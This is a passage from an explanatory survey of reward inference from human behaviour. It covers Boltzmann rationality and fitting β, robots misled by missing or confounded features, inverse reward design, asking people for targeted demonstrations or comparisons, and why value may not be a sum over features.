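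The right β also depends on what the person is doing. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to steer through a grid with slippery controls and to compare pairs of paths. Fitting β improved inference from the steering but made little difference for the comparisons, which people got almost entirely right. Fitting β helped most when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. Comparing two well-chosen paths reveals more than demonstrating one if the person is very noisy, but less if the person is careful. A low β therefore isn't always the safe choice, because a robot that underestimates how reliable people's comparisons are may request the less informative kind of feedback.

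### How accurate the model has to be

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model gives a nearly correct reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that it does so only under certain conditions. They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average gap between the log-probability of the person's actions under the true process and under the observer's model.

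Their negative result applies to any task with continuous actions. There is always a possible person whose behaviour is close to the model but whose reward the observer gets badly wrong, however small a divergence we allow and whatever data the observer has. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward is highest at some unknown number θ. The person is Boltzmann-rational, except that when θ is almost 0, they hugely overvalue a tiny interval around 1. The observer sees the person choose 1 once and infers that θ is close to 1, when it is close to 0.

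The two models stay close because the interval is extremely narrow. Although 1 is the most likely single point, the person rarely picks anything in the interval, so a longer record would usually include many other numbers, which would correct the mistake. Hong and colleagues describe the construction as adversarial and unlikely in practice.

The positive result limits the squared error in the reward's parameters to 2D/c on average, where D is the divergence at the true reward and c measures how sharply the data favour one reward over others. With unlimited data, the bound follows from the fact that no model can give the person's behaviour a higher average log-probability than the true process does. Under the observer's model, the true reward falls short of that maximum by D, so the best-fitting reward can beat the true one by at most D. If the average log-probability curves downwards by at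 least c in every direction, a reward at distance d from the best fit must do worse by at least cd²/2. The squared distance between the true reward and the best fit is therefore at most 2D/c.

This requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward's parameters. Roughly, if increasing a parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who goes up could therefore have a θ of 2 or 8, and a slight error in the model could switch the observer's estimate from one to the other.

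The result doesn't contradict the simulations by Chan and colleagues, because their models were not close to correct. In the worked example above, the divergence at β = 10 is about 30, so the bound guarantees very little.

Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the assumed discount factor. This bears on a question Skalse and Abate left open when they proved that a wrong discount factor can change which policies look best. But the constant of proportionality can be very large. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound allows a divergence of up to 167. The result shows that the divergence vanishes as the discount factors converge, but not that a difference of 0.01 is harmless.

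The experiments were more encouraging than the formula. The researchers simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated the chance of slipping, or who were still learning to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the observer's model approached the players' actual behaviour, the error in the inferred reward shrank without sudden jumps. But the observer had to infer only one number in each experiment, such as the position of the landing pad. The researchers also improved the model of the real players by gradually blending in their actual behaviour, and a model developed in practice might improve less smoothly.

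### Habits as whole policies

The Boltzmann model can also accommodate repeated mistakes if the agent chooses a whole policy instead of single actions or trips. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) proposes this version, in which a policy's probability is proportional to exp(βJ), where J is the expected total reward from following it. In this model, each person keeps to one policy, so yesterday's behaviour is evidence about today's.

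Their example is a man who has taken route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows his reward, a Boltzmann rule applied to single trips predicts route B on the fifth day with the same probability as on the first.

Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, and A takes one minute longer. The man has a habit of taking one of them, which he follows nine days out of ten. A habit of taking A makes his trip 0.8 minutes longer on average than a habit of taking B, so with β = 1 the observer initially gives the A habit a probability of 31%.

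| Trips on A so far | P(next trip is on A), single trips | P(next trip is on A), policies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 35% |
| One | 27% | 74% |
| Four | 27% | 90% |

The difference also matters when the observer doesn't know his reward. Suppose route A is equally likely to be a minute worse for him or, because of something he enjoys there, a minute better. After four trips on A, the single-trip model gives a 98% probability that he prefers it. The policy model gives only 69%, because a bad habit would produce the same record. More trips on A would never raise that probability, which is a drawback if he really prefers A.

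Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. There are too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network that turns each random input into a different policy. The observer knew the reward and had to predict each player's next action from the game so far. On three kitchen layouts, the ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did almost as well as a model trained on other people's games, even though it learned only from the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

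Two details make the ordinary Boltzmann model's failure less striking. Players stayed put in most of their actions, so a model could score well just by predicting that they wouldn't move. With these actions removed, the Boltzmann model predicted better, though still not as well as the other two. The researchers also set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players. With a fitted β, the model should do no worse than random guessing, which is what β = 0 gives.

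An artificial partner trained with the policy model also cooperated better with a simulated human than a partner trained with the Boltzmann model did. Letting the partner remember the human's earlier actions made little difference, so this experiment doesn't show that the partner benefited from adapting to individual habits. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference too, but they left that for later work.

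### What other remedies need to know

Since behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes, every alternative to random noise needs some other source of knowledge.

| Remedy | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|
| Fit β | The person's reward on some calibration tasks |
| Infer a distribution over policies | How the environment works, β, and how consistent people are |
| Model a planner with limited search | How the environment works, how the agent searches for a plan, and a list of possible goals |
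| Infer the agent's computation budget | How the agent searches and how it judges unfinished plans |
| Learn to map behaviour to rewards | The rewards on many tasks where people behave as they will later |
| Model a learner | How the agent's choices improve and, to recover reward values, β |

People often make mistakes because they stop thinking too soon. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it has explored a randomly chosen number of states. The agent then follows the most promising partial plan and searches again when that runs out. The observer keeps many guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends the plans as the agent moves, and gives more weight to the guesses that match the agent's actions.

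A model that treats the agent as a limited planner can infer the agent's goal even when the agent fails to reach it. In one maze, an agent that wants a blue gem uses its only key on a door that brings it closer, then gets stuck because it should have collected two more keys first. The model still infers that the agent wanted the blue gem. In another maze, an agent goes back for a second key. Under the limited-planner model, this is evidence of a new plan to reach the blue gem. A Boltzmann model still gives a high probability to the yellow gem, because it treats turning back as a fairly likely random mistake.

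Eight people watched ten such recordings and judged which gem the agent wanted. Their judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with the limited-planner model's and 0.51 with the Boltzmann model's. The sample is small, and the correlations measure agreement with human observers, who may themselves be wrong. In a separate test on mazes that five people had solved, the limited-planner model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time when given three quarters of the route, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible goals. The model was not fitted to these people, so it seems to tolerate some error in its assumptions about how people plan.

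In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) infer both what an agent wants and how far it searches. Suppose an agent chooses an orange star over a blue one when both are easy to find, but settles for the blue one when the path to the orange star is just as short but harder to work out. A limit on the agent's search explains the switch, but a Boltzmann rule can't, because the stars and the distances have the same values in both cases. The method is practical when the agent's search improves its answer step by step, because the observer can run the search once and read off what the agent would do at every search budget.

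In simulated mazes with five exits, this method predicted 44% of the agents' actions, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model with a fitted β. It also recovered the agents' budgets, which ranged from 1 to 20 steps, while the fitted β was about the same for all of them. But the researchers had generated the data with their own model, so the test strongly favoured the method. On human data from chess and a game of describing colours, the method matched or beat the Boltzmann model, and the inferred budgets tracked the players' skill.

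An observer with enough examples of behaviour paired with known rewards may not need a model of people's mistakes. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on such examples to predict the reward directly from behaviour. They prove that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, its predictions approach the average reward among tasks that produce the same behaviour, which is the best any method could do on average.

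In one experiment, a simulated robot arm reached towards an object's target location without picking the object up. The network inferred a reward from these gestures, and another arm trained on that reward moved the object 82% of the way to its target on average, compared with 90% for an arm trained on the true reward. Methods that imitate the demonstrations made no progress. The network also handled arms that consistently aimed at the wrong place, because it could learn to reverse the error.

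The method needed 1,280 training tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states labelled with their rewards. With only 80 tasks and 100 labels each, performance fell almost to zero on pick-and-place, but only about halfway on the simpler task of reaching for a point. All the demonstrators were programs. To use the method on people, a researcher would need to know their rewards on many tasks, and the people would have to make the same mistakes on those tasks as in the situations of interest. Ghosal and colleagues face a milder form of this problem, since they need only enough calibration tasks to estimate one number.

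People who are still learning make mistakes that repeat for a while and then stop. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers what an observer can infer from learners, including no-regret learners, whose average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. An observer who assumes that a no-regret learner's latest choice is the best one does almost as well as the learner. But no method is guaranteed to recover the values of the options, because the learner may stop making mistakes.

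The second kind of learner gradually becomes Boltzmann-rational, so it never stops making some mistakes, and their frequency reveals the values. For one-off choices, the observer only has to find the rewards that would lead a Boltzmann-rational chooser to pick each option as often as the learner has so far. The paper proves that this works if the observer knows β and the sum of the rewards. Suppose someone picks between thrillers and comedies at random for the first 20 films, then chooses thrillers 88% of the time, and β = 1. The true difference in value is 2. The observer's estimate averages about 1.4 after 100 films and 1.9 after 1,000, because the early random choices make up a shrinking share of the record.

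## Robots taught with missing or untested features

A robot can learn the wrong goal from a person even if the person is exactly Boltzmann-rational and the value of each option is a weighted sum of its features. The robot's feature list may leave out something the person cares about, or the demonstrations may never show two listed features varying separately. The robot needs a longer feature list in the first case and different demonstrations or well-chosen questions in the second.

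### A missing feature

A man is teaching a robot arm to carry his coffee. He wants the cup to stay away from his body and doesn't care how high it travels. The robot records the cup's height but not its distance from him. On each trip he chooses between a high path and a low one, and 88% of the time he picks the one further from his body.

If the low path is the further one on half the trips, he takes it half the time overall, so the robot finds no preference about height and treats his choices as noise. If the low path is always the further one, he takes it 88% of the time, and the robot infers that he likes the cup kept low. It will then carry the cup low even where that means passing close to him. This mistake is harder to notice than apparent noise because height seems to explain his choices well.

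### Two features that always vary together

Now suppose the robot has every feature it needs. A woman wants the cup kept away from her laptop, and the robot records the cup's distance from the laptop and from the edge of the table. In the training room, the laptop sits right at the edge, so each of the arm's three possible paths is as far from the laptop as from the edge. The distances are 10, 20 and 30 cm, so the paths' features, in units of 10 cm, are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3).

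If her weights are (1, 0), the paths are worth 1, 2 and 3, and at β = 1 she takes the furthest one 67% of the time. Any two weights that add up to one give the paths these same values, so no number of demonstrations in this room can distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or even (2, −1), which rewards carrying the cup close to the edge.

In a new room, the laptop is well away from the edge. Path A passes 30 cm from the laptop and 10 cm from the edge, and path B passes 10 cm from the laptop and 30 cm from the edge.

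| Weights (laptop, edge) | Takes the furthest path, training room | Takes path A over path B, new room |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 67% | 88% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 67% | 50% |
| (0, 1) | 67% | 12% |
| (2, −1) | 67% | 99.8% |

The paths she turns down are also evidence about her weights. If the training room had also contained a path like A and she had never taken it, her choices would have been evidence against the weights (1, 0), which make A as good as the best path there. The ambiguity is complete only because the two distances are equal on every available path.

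As with potential shaping, the ambiguity matters only if the environment changes. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a robot that learns to bake in one kitchen. The robot's candidate rewards need to include the true one only if the robot will also work elsewhere.

An instruction can sometimes separate the features. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop". A language model selects which of 19 measurements of the scene the sentence concerns, and training penalises the learned reward for depending on the others. If the sentence is only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. The method did up to 15% better than earlier language-based methods,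 with up to 4.7 times less data. In the training room above, though, "Stay away" alone would fit both the laptop and the edge, and the method would keep both readings.

### Lava that the designer forgot

People who write a reward by hand face the same problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She writes a reward and checks it on a map of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, and if it takes her reward literally, it may drive through it.

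Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that

P(written reward | true weights w) ∝ exp(βw · f),

where f lists the feature totals that the robot would collect on the training map if it followed the written reward. This is the Boltzmann rule with whole reward functions as the options, and β measures how good Alice is at choosing among them. Since the training map has no lava, the lava entry in f is zero for every reward she could have written. The true weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's belief about it stays at the prior.

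The robot also has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose it considers the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) equally likely in the new room with the laptop. Paths A and B are each worth 2 on average, and a path 18 cm from both the laptop and the edge is worth 1.8. A robot that maximises the average picks A or B, which may turn out to be worth only 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot picks the path with the best worst case, here the middle one. A worst case, unlike an average, can depend on where each feature's zero lies, so the researchers had to choose a reference point. Measuring features relative to their totals on the training map worked best.

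In tests on simulated maps with about 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In another test, two sensors always gave matching readings of the terrain during training, but on the test map, lava produced the target's reading on one sensor and grass's reading on the other. The sensors were confounded, like the laptop and the table edge, and the cautious robot headed for a target that registered as a target on both sensors.

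In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw readings for each patch of ground. It still tended to avoid lava, because lava produced readings whose reward the training map had not tested. It did worse when the reward depended on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, since the classifier could label lava as a target. The method can therefore cope with a hazard that has no feature of its own, provided the hazard affects the robot's readings. It would not help the man with the coffee, because the robot doesn't measure his distance from the cup in any form.

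A cautious robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as an unexpected pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note. They suggest asking the designer follow-up questions. The designer can also write a separate reward for each of several environments. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines such rewards by treating each as an observation about the true reward. This helps if terrain that is missing from one map appears on another.

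### Low apparent rationality as a warning

When a feature is missing, a person's behaviour may look careless under every goal the robot can consider. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a sign that a feature may be missing. The robot infers β along with the weights instead of assuming a value. Choices alone can't determine the scale of the weights, so the robot considers only weight vectors of length one. In the experiments, it compared 19 weight vectors and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100. For each combination, it calculated the probability of the demonstration relative to 1,500 sampled trajectories, then applied Bayes' rule.

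A smaller example has three paths, which some set of weights values at 0, −2 and −4. The table shows how probable the demonstration is under those weights.

| β | Demonstration is the best path | Demonstration is the middle path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 34% | 33% |
| 1 | 87% | 12% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | About 2 in a billion |

If some set of weights makes the demonstration the best path, the robot favours that set with a high β. If the demonstration is mediocre under every set, the lowest β fits best for all of them, and the robot can stop and ask for help. It can also carry on, because when β is close to zero all weights predict nearly the same choices, so the demonstration barely changes the robot's beliefs about them.

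Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distance from the table and from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, β was low whatever the weights.

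However, the warning failed when the person was in a different position, even though the arm's start and end points were the same. Some demonstrated paths that avoided the person now avoided the laptop too, and the robot became confident that the people who gave those demonstrations cared about the laptop. A longer feature list can make this failure more likely, because a robot that can consider more goals will more easily find one that fits a single demonstration.

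The method also gave false alarms. The robot estimated a low β for people who tried to keep the cup close to the table, although that feature was on its list. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually. The robot recovered the right weights only when it combined all 12 demonstrations. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a person who isn't Boltzmann-rational, so someone with a consistent bias could also produce a low β.

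For physical corrections, where someone pushes the arm as it moves, the robot needs an answer almost immediately. It estimates β as

k / [2λ(actual effort − least effort)].

Effort here is the squared size of the push, and the least effort is the squared size of the smallest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount. The constant k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ measures how much people mind effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down and wastes little effort. Someone trying to level a tilted cup may also lower it, but wastes more effort. If two people push down equally hard, but one also pushes sideways by 0.5 and the other by 2, they waste 0.25 and 4 units of effort, so the estimated β is sixteen times lower for the second person.

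Another 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β brought it significantly closer to the desired behaviour than using a fixed β, and people reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. But people did not rate the robot that estimated β as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. A robot that ignores a correction avoids learning the wrong thing from it, but still doesn't learn what the person meant to teach.

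### Asking for better demonstrations

Someone demonstrating how to carry a cup may concentrate on keeping it upright and let its distance from a laptop vary, even if that distance matters to them. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a method for finding such under-taught features and asking about them. The model gives each feature its own β, so a path's probability is proportional to exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …). If a feature's β is zero, its weight has no effect on the person's choices, so the demonstrations carry no information about that weight.

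The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. To determine how much variance is high, the researchers simulate demonstrators who attend to the feature and others who ignore it. The robot then compares every possible set of under-taught features and picks the most probable one. For example, if the observed variance in laptop distance is nine times as likely for a demonstrator who ignores that distance as for one who attends to it, an even prior gives a 90% probability that the feature is under-taught. A language model removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task, so that the robot doesn't ask about them.

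Next, the robot reports which feature it is uncertain about and requests new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from the combined data, assuming a low β for that feature in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and the opposite for the other features.

This method would miss the confounded pair in the training room. The woman usually keeps the cup far from both the laptop and the edge, so neither distance varies much and both look well taught. Merker and colleagues note that features are often correlated in practice, but their calculation treats the variances as independent.

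In simulations, a robot arm carried a coffee cup past a laptop and a person. Four features mattered: the distances from the laptop, the person and the table, and how upright the cup was. The robot saw 10 demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, then up to five more that targeted the features it had asked about. It generally learned a better reward than robots that asked about features at random, whichever feature was under-taught, though the advantage varied when two were. It still matched or beat them when the researchers added four irrelevant objects, such as an apple and a fork. The simulated people chose by the same rule the robot's model assumed, which favoured the method.

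Merker and colleagues then tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person knew all four objectives and gave three demonstrations for each of two tasks under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without explanation, showed what it would currently do, or named the under-taught feature. The feature it named was always the correct one, so the study tested the explanations and not the robot's ability to detect under-taught features.

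| Request | Change in learned reward | Workload (0–100) | People who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Robot shows its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Robot names the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The changes are small on a reward scale that runs from 0 for the worst test path to 1 for the best, but naming the feature did significantly better than the alternatives. The differences in workload and preference were not significant.

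Most of the gain came from how the robot used the demonstrations. When it gave all demonstrations and features the same β, demonstrations that followed an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as the other demonstrations. When it used separate values of β in every condition, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. Information about what a demonstration is meant to teach seems to matter more than any improvement in the demonstration itself. Without an explanation, the robot has no good reason to assume that the person was attending to the right feature, because people who watched its current behaviour often misidentified what it had failed to learn.

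The explanations did lead people to let the other features vary more, as one would expect if they were focusing on the named one. But people also differed more from one another on the named feature, because the request was ambiguous. Some showed a safe working distance from the laptop, while others kept the arm as far away as possible.

### Asking people to compare paths

Asking a person for more demonstrations requires them to repeat a task they have already struggled with. In a follow-up study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead showed the person two paths and asked which one they preferred.

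The robot chooses the pair of paths from which it expects to learn most about the weights. Suppose it assigns equal probability to the woman's weights being (1, 0) or (0, 1). In the new room, she would choose path A over path B 88% of the time under the first set of weights and 12% under the second. Her answer would provide 0.47 bits of information on average, and one bit would be enough to identify the weights. Comparing any two paths from the training room would provide no information, because she would choose each path with the same probability under both sets of weights.

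This works badly if the robot starts out confident but wrong, as it may after demonstrations that neglected a feature. Merker and colleagues therefore edit the robot's beliefs before it asks anything. They summarise what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the weights. They keep this distribution for well-taught features, replace it with a flat one for under-taught features, and replace it with one concentrated near zero for irrelevant features. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the under-taught features, so the robot chooses pairs of paths that differ in them.

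The simulations used two scenes, one with the coffee cup and one in which an arm carried a sharp utensil near a stove and a person. Across 20 combinations of scene and under-taught features, the edited beliefs improved the reward by an average of 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions about the utensil. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence about the under-taught ones. When the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as under-taught, it discarded good evidence and started from a worse position.

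In the user study, 12 people compared paths for the coffee task, answering 10 questions for each of two under-taught features. The initial demonstrations were simulated, and the researchers told the robot which feature was under-taught. Editing the beliefs and naming the feature each significantly improved the reward, by about the same amount, and combining them worked best. Naming the feature also reduced reported workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100. Physical demand averaged 3.8, compared with 31.7 for people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study.

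The drawback of naming the feature is that if people attend only to the laptop when they answer, the robot learns nothing about how to trade off distance from the laptop against the other features. This happened in simulations with one under-taught feature, where the reward improved over the first few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the robot learns, but have not yet tested this.

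They also ran some of the learned rewards on a real arm that carried a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected distance from the cat, the standard method still took the knife substantially closer to the cat after ten questions than the method with edited beliefs did. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, the methods behaved alike, because the available paths varied so much in blade direction that even random pairs were informative about it.

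### A feature that nobody has named

Both methods for asking questions start from a list of candidate features. A robot that doesn't measure the cup's distance from a person's body can't detect that this distance varies, pick two paths that differ in it, or mention it in a request. A low β might show that a feature is missing without identifying which one.

The person can sometimes supply the missing feature. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), someone watching the robot might object, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, it names a new one and writes code to measure it. It can also broaden a feature, so that the robot avoids all electronics, and remove features that seem irrelevant. Adding features isn't always enough. In simulated tests, an earlier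 method that could only add them achieved the best possible reward when a feature was missing, but got only 59% of the way from the worst reward to the best when an existing feature was too narrow.

A feature can measure something other than what its name suggests. In the kitchen with the cat, the robot measured its distance from the centre of the cooktop, so its arm could pass close to the edge of the stove while the measured distance was still large.

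Spoken corrections also depend on someone seeing the mistake and being able to say what is wrong. It is reasonable to expect this when a cup passes too close to a laptop, but not when a danger hasn't come up yet. For example, Alice had no reason to mention lava while her robot was crossing dirt and grass.

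## Coffee with milk: when value is not a sum over features

A robot can measure every feature a person cares about and still misjudge what she wants, because features may matter only in combination. Suppose coffee with milk has a value of 1 for a woman, while black coffee, milk alone and an empty tray each have a value of 0. Under the linear value assumption, milk must add the same value to a tray whether or not there is coffee on it, but for her it adds 1 with coffee and 0 without. No pair of weights can reproduce these values, so watching her for longer would not fix the error.

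### A test with four options

The test is easiest to see with objects that are either red or blue and either crosses or rings. If an object's value is a weight for its colour plus a weight for its shape, then

V(red cross) + V(blue ring) = V(red ring) + V(blue cross),

because each side adds up the same four weights. Rearranging and multiplying by β gives

β[V(red cross) − V(red ring)] = β[V(blue cross) − V(blue ring)].

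The left side is the log-odds of choosing a red cross over a red ring, and the right side is the log-odds of choosing a blue cross over a blue ring. Someone who takes the red cross 88% of the time must therefore take the blue cross 88% of the time.

The test works without knowing β or any of the weights. It doesn't require the exponential either, since any rule in which the probability depends only on the difference in value, such as Thurstone's, also predicts equal percentages. But it assumes that β is the same for both pairs. If someone chose carefully among red objects and carelessly among blue ones, the percentages would differ even if value were a sum over features. Carelessness can move a percentage towards 50% but not past it, so a preference for the cross among red objects and the ring among blue ones is clearer evidence of an interaction.

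The table shows four goals and, for each, the weighted sum with the smallest total squared error. The values are for the red cross, red ring, blue cross and blue ring, in that order.

| Goal | True values | Best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Anything red | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Only a red cross | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.25, 0.25, −0.25 |
| Red, a cross, or both | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25 |
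| Exactly one of the two | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |

Each fitted value is the average for the object's colour plus the average for its shape, minus the overall average. For someone who wants only a red cross, the red objects average 0.5, the crosses average 0.5 and all four average 0.25, so the red cross gets 0.75.

This fit implies preferences among worthless objects. At β = 2, she would pick between a red ring and a blue ring at random, but the fitted values predict that she'll take the red one 73% of the time. They also understate her real preference, predicting 73% for the red cross over the red ring when the true figure is 88%. Fitting the weights directly to her choices, with all six pairs equally common, gives 71% in both cases. The error does little harm while red crosses are available, because the fit still ranks them first. When they run out, a robot that uses the fit will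 spend effort fetching her a red ring, which is worthless to her.

For "exactly one of the two", the best weights for colour and shape are both zero, even though at β = 2 this person takes a red ring over a red cross 88% of the time. A robot that estimates β along with the weights, as Bobu and colleagues' did, would conclude that the person chooses almost at random. Giving each object its own value would fit the choices perfectly, so the error comes from summing over features, not from the choice rule.

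### Values that a sum can rank but not reproduce

Whether values add up also depends on the scale. Suppose a man chooses between shifts that pay £10 or £20 an hour and last two or six hours, and he values a shift by its total pay. The short shifts pay £20 and £40, and the long ones £60 and £120. Total pay is the rate times the hours, but a sum can still rank the shifts correctly, because the logarithm of the pay is the log of the rate plus the log of the hours. Luce (1965) gives the example of kinetic energy, which is proportional to mass times the square of speed. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum that ranks moving bodies in the same order.

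The man's choices still fail the four-option test. The higher rate is worth 3 more on a long shift and 1 more on a short one, so at β = 1 he takes it 95% of the time for long shifts and 73% for short ones. If he never made mistakes, he would take it every time in both cases, and an observer who saw only those choices would have no evidence against a sum over features.

This conclusion depends on the choice rule, though. If the odds between two shifts equalled the ratio of their pay, which Luce's axiom also allows, he would take the higher rate two times out of three at either length. An observer who assumed the Boltzmann rule would then infer that he values shifts by the logarithm of their pay, which is the sum of the logarithms of rate and length. When rescaling the value can turn it into a sum, as it does here, the observer can attribute the linear model's failure to either the value or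 the choice rule.

Rescaling the features cannot make their sum give the right value for coffee with milk. The woman is indifferent between black coffee and an empty tray, so coffee must have a weight of zero. Milk must also have a weight of zero, for the same reason, so the sum would make coffee with milk worthless too.

Gambles can also fix the scale. Suppose one coin toss decides between coffee with milk and an empty tray, and another decides between black coffee and a glass of milk. Someone who values coffee with milk as the sum of its parts, and judges a gamble by its average value, would be indifferent between the two tosses. The woman would much prefer the first.

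An observer who has only a ranking can use additive conjoint measurement, a theory of when a sum can reproduce that ranking. *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement* credits the theory to Debreu in 1960 and to Luce and the statistician John Tukey in 1964. Physicists can measure length by laying rods end to end, but preferences can't be combined this way. In a paper that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes, Luce and Tukey showed that comparisons between pairs of attributes could be used for measurement instead.

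One of the theory's conditions is that changing one attribute never reverses the ranking of the levels of another. With three or more levels of each attribute, that isn't enough to guarantee that value is a sum. Suppose a woman prefers a salary of £40,000 with 20 days' holiday to £30,000 with 25 days, and £50,000 with 25 days to £40,000 with 30. If value is a sum, the rise to £40,000 is worth more than the first five extra days, and the rise to £50,000 is worth more than the next five, so she must prefer £50,000 with 20 days to £30,000 with 30. If she doesn't, no sum can match her ranking, even though she always prefers more money and more holiday. These conditions describe rankings without errors, so they are awkward to apply to people who sometimes choose by mistake.

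Decision analysts use a related condition called preferential independence, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in their textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. A group of attributes has this property if a person's ranking of options that differ only in those attributes does not depend on the values of the other attributes. If at least three attributes matter and every group of them has the property, a sum over the attributes can represent the person's ranking, subject to some technical conditions. The woman's preferences do not meet this requirement, because she cares about milk only when there is coffee.

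Philosophers have debated the same assumption for over a century. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore called a whole "organic" if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is consciousness of a beautiful object, which seems worth far more than consciousness alone plus an object that nobody sees. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised moral arguments that conclude a factor never makes a difference because it makes none in one pair of cases. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses Kant's view that happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Preferring crosses among red objects and rings among blue ones follows the same pattern. Schwarz, however, in *Is value additive?*, defends the view that a thing's goodness is always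 the sum of the goodness of its features.

### Any goal is linear over enough features

Brown argues that additivity hardly constrains the values of wholes, because whatever those values are, we can nearly always assign values to the parts that add up to them. Brown counts facts such as "the person is virtuous or happy" as parts, which provides enough parts to match any pattern. Anyone who fits rewards and can add features can use a similar defence. If the robot's list includes a feature for "coffee and milk together", a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else reproduces the woman's values exactly. "Exactly one of the two" needs a weight of 1 on each feature and −2 on their product. In the extreme case, the list has a separate feature for every possible state. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) point out in *It's a matter of timescale* that any reward function that depends only on the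 state is then a list of weights.

Shi and Knox (2026) choose a linear reward in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They cite Ng and Russell's argument that non-linearity can go into the features, and add that linear rewards are easier to interpret and fit. In their method, a person compares two invented outcomes, and each answer shows which side of a plane the true weights lie on. A well-chosen question cuts the remaining region of possible weights roughly in half. This works only if value is linear in the weights. It also needs reliable answers, because one wrong answer could rule out the true weights.

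The defence requires more weights. With ten yes-or-no features, adding all 45 pairwise products gives a model 55 weights, and using a separate feature for each combination gives it 1,024. The bound on the number of questions in Shi and Knox's method grows slightly faster than the number of weights, so it would be more than five times as high for 55 weights as for 10, and more than a hundred times as high for 1,024. If each combination had its own weight, choices among a hundred combinations would also provide no information about the other 924.

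Pairwise products may still not be enough. If the woman wants coffee with milk only when it has no sugar, the model needs a product of three features, and ten features give 120 such products.

| Model of value | Numbers to learn for ten yes-or-no features | Interactions it can represent |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 10 | None |
| Sum with pairwise products | 55 | Between two features |
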